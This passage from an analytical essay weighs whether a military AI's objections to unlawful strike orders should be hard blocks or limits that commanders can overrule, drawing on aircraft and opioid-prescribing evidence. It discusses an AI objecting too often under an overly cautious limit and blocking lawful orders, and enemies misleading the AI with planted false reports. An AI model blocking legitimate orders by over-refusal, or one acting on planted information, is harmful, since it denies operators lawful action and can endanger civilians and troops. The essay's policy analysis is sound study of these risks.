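| Chronic pain | No | -6.9 | -8.8 to -5.1 |

The clearest fall was therefore among patients the law exempted. New prescriptions also dropped among chronic pain patients with a history of cancer. The sharp fall came three months after the law, when the insurer introduced its own seven-day cap on what it would pay for, so the doctors' software was probably not the main cause. Maierhofer and colleagues suspect that the insurer treated some long-term patients who had changed insurers as new to opioids.

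The data covered only eight months after the law took effect and excluded 45 per cent of people with new prescriptions because their records gave no matching diagnosis. A later analysis led by Beltran did find lasting falls in days' supply among surgical patients, so the law probably had some of its intended effect. Neither Aran's team nor Maierhofer's measured overdoses or untreated pain, the harms that B and H would have to represent.

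Whoever sets a limit tends to guard against the mistake that would harm them most. A company that feared blame for an unlawful strike would make its AI object too often, just as North Carolina's hospitals set opioid limits that triggered too often, while a defence ministry that feared failed missions more would make it object too seldom. In both cases, officers could come to assume that the limit set in the AI is the legal one.

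### Who bears the consequences

A pilot who wrongly overrides a limit may die with his passengers, so he has a strong reason to be careful, whereas a commander rarely shares the fate of the people he attacks. Filler argues that danger and closeness used to make soldiers hesitate before killing, and that remote warfare removes that restraint and leaves more to institutional discipline. If he is right, officers will overrule an AI system's correct objections more readily than pilots override correct limits.

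The hospital evidence is more useful than the cockpit evidence for operators who face no personal risk, because a doctor doesn't take the drugs he prescribes. Doctors prescribed fewer needless antibiotics when colleagues could read their reasons, so an institution can partly make up for the missing risk. Filler notes that drone crews who watch people for long periods often feel close to them and can suffer moral injury, so distance doesn't always make people indifferent. But a commander who reads a two-line summary of the target has not had that experience.

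A commander shares some of the consequences of a wrongful block, because the soldiers who die waiting for the strike may be his own. Even a conscientious commander will therefore tend to give B more weight than H. Ideally, the person who reviews his override should have no troops in the same battle.

### Mistakes and intentions

Pilots almost never want to stall or hit the ground, so aircraft limits mostly catch mistakes. An unlawful order can also be a mistake, for instance if a commander has old intelligence about who is in a building. He will probably be grateful if the AI objects. But he may know that the people there are civilians and want them dead, in which case a warning gives him no new information.

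Let d be the share of wrong orders that are intended. If r_m is the chance that a commander overrides when he is merely mistaken, and r_i is the chance when he means to break the law, then:

r = (1 − d) × r_m + d × r_i

Suppose that an override with an extra step still lets through 10% of the wrong orders officers give by mistake and 95% of those they give intentionally. About 19% of all wrong orders would get through if one in ten were intentional, and about 53% if half were. An army that tested the override only on officers making honest mistakes would measure 10% and overestimate how well the extra step protects civilians.

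A hard limit would stop these commanders only if they had no other means, and Calley's men at My Lai needed only rifles. A soft limit that records when a commander overrules a legal warning also puts him at risk, which he can avoid by giving the order over the radio. Some determined offenders will avoid the system, whichever kind of limit it has.

An objection may have more effect on the people who must carry out the order. Most of them did not plan the crime, and some will hesitate if they see a specific warning that the people in the building are civilians. The warning would also make it harder for them to plead superior orders afterwards, because they could not easily claim ignorance. But a false objection could make a crew hesitate over a lawful order while their own side is under fire.

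Holland Michel's argument that a machine's refusal takes away the commander's capacity to comply with the law also arises from the possibility of intentional wrongdoing. Stall limits raise no similar concern about depriving pilots of the chance to choose not to stall.

### Emergencies and necessity

Under American regulations, a pilot in an emergency may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The law of war has no such general exception. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines military necessity as permitting only measures that the law does not otherwise prohibit (quoted in Grimal and Pollard). A commander cannot justify shooting prisoners by showing that guarding them would slow his advance.

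A commander is never right to proceed with an attack that an AI has correctly identified as manifestly unlawful, so an override is useful there only because the AI may be mistaken. Drug limits are different because the rule itself has exceptions. Some of Penn's patients needed both warfarin and the antibiotic, even if the software had read their records correctly.

Even so, if unlawful orders are rare, the commander could be right most of the times the limit triggers. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and that the AI catches it but also wrongly flags one lawful order in 1,000. In 10,000 orders it raises one correct objection and about ten false ones, so q is about 0.91. If commanders overrule 90 per cent of the false objections and 50 per cent of the correct ones, a soft limit does better than a hard one unless a wrong override does more than 18 times as much harm as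 a wrongful block. An override that led to a massacre might well do that much harm. These figures are again invented, but they show that a strict law does not by itself determine whether the limit should be soft or hard.

Emergencies also matter to doubtful orders, because they can change the facts that determine whether an order is lawful. If an enemy column is about to shell a town, destroying the column brings a greater military advantage, and a strike that would have been disproportionate an hour earlier may now be lawful. A commander who says that the strike is necessary may mean that the AI lacks information about the column. In that case, he should be able to correct the AI's information without declaring that he is breaking the law.

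### Feedback that comes late or never

A pilot who exceeds the stall angle learns of the mistake within seconds, and Airbus can set its limits by measuring the stall in flight. By contrast, investigators may never reach the site of a military strike, and the attacker may keep its intelligence secret. Even when the main facts are public, lawyers can disagree about whether a strike was lawful, as they did over the survivors of the September 2025 boat strike.

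North Carolina's opioid limit had a milder version of this problem. PAINWeek's *Overprescribing is a Problem, According to New State Law* describes breaches of the limit as "Hard to Tell, Hard to Enforce". A seven-day prescription is legal after surgery but too long for a first visit about a sprained ankle, so some pharmacists telephoned prescribers to ask which kind of patient they were treating.

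Without reliable answers, an army can't tell whether its officers overrule too many objections or too few. Reviewers' own mistakes can swamp the result when wrong overrides are rare. If w is the true share of wrong overrides and reviewers misjudge a fraction e of cases in either direction, the share they report is:

reported share = w × (1 − e) + (1 − w) × e

If officers are wrong in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers misjudge 5 per cent of cases, the reviewers would report an officer error rate of 6.8 per cent. That is more than three times the true figure, because most of the officers they blamed would have been right.

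AI also increases the number of cases to review. Assaad and Dorsey warn that targeting systems can generate so much data so quickly that it becomes harder to follow the law. Filler partly answers this concern by noting that software can record the information it processed and the options it rejected, often in more detail than people can remember. He adds that such a record is only evidence, and someone still has to judge the decision.

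Hospitals manage without certainty by having experts review a sample of overrides. Military lawyers could do the same without waiting for a final court ruling, judging each order by what the commander knew at the time. Exercises could provide firmer estimates of s and r, because the organisers decide beforehand which orders are unlawful. They can't provide q, which depends on how often real commanders give such orders. Officers who know they are being tested will also probably be more careful than usual.

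### An enemy who knows the limit

An enemy can adapt to an AI's limits, whereas ice and turbulence don't adapt to an aircraft's software. If he learns that the AI blocks every strike near a hospital, he can park his rocket launchers beside one. He can also feed it false information. Two frozen sensors were enough to mislead the Lufthansa A321, and a few planted reports of families in a command post might mislead an AI too. Tricks like these make it more likely that commanders are right when the limit triggers, which strengthens the case for letting them overrule it.

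Fighters were hiding among civilians long before AI, because the law of war is public and they know that their opponents may obey it. A hard limit on a military AI gives them an added advantage only where it is stricter or cruder than the law. For instance, a hospital from which fighters launch attacks can lose its legal protection after a warning, but an AI that blocks strikes on a list of hospitals would continue to protect the fighters there.

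An enemy can exploit a soft limit too, by staging enough false alarms that officers learn to dismiss the AI's objections, including the correct ones, much as doctors learn to dismiss drug alerts. This raises r, which makes the soft limit worse.

Keeping the limits secret might make them harder to exploit, but it would leave the army's own officers unprepared for them, just as the Lion Air crew were unprepared for the 737 MAX's undisclosed trim software.
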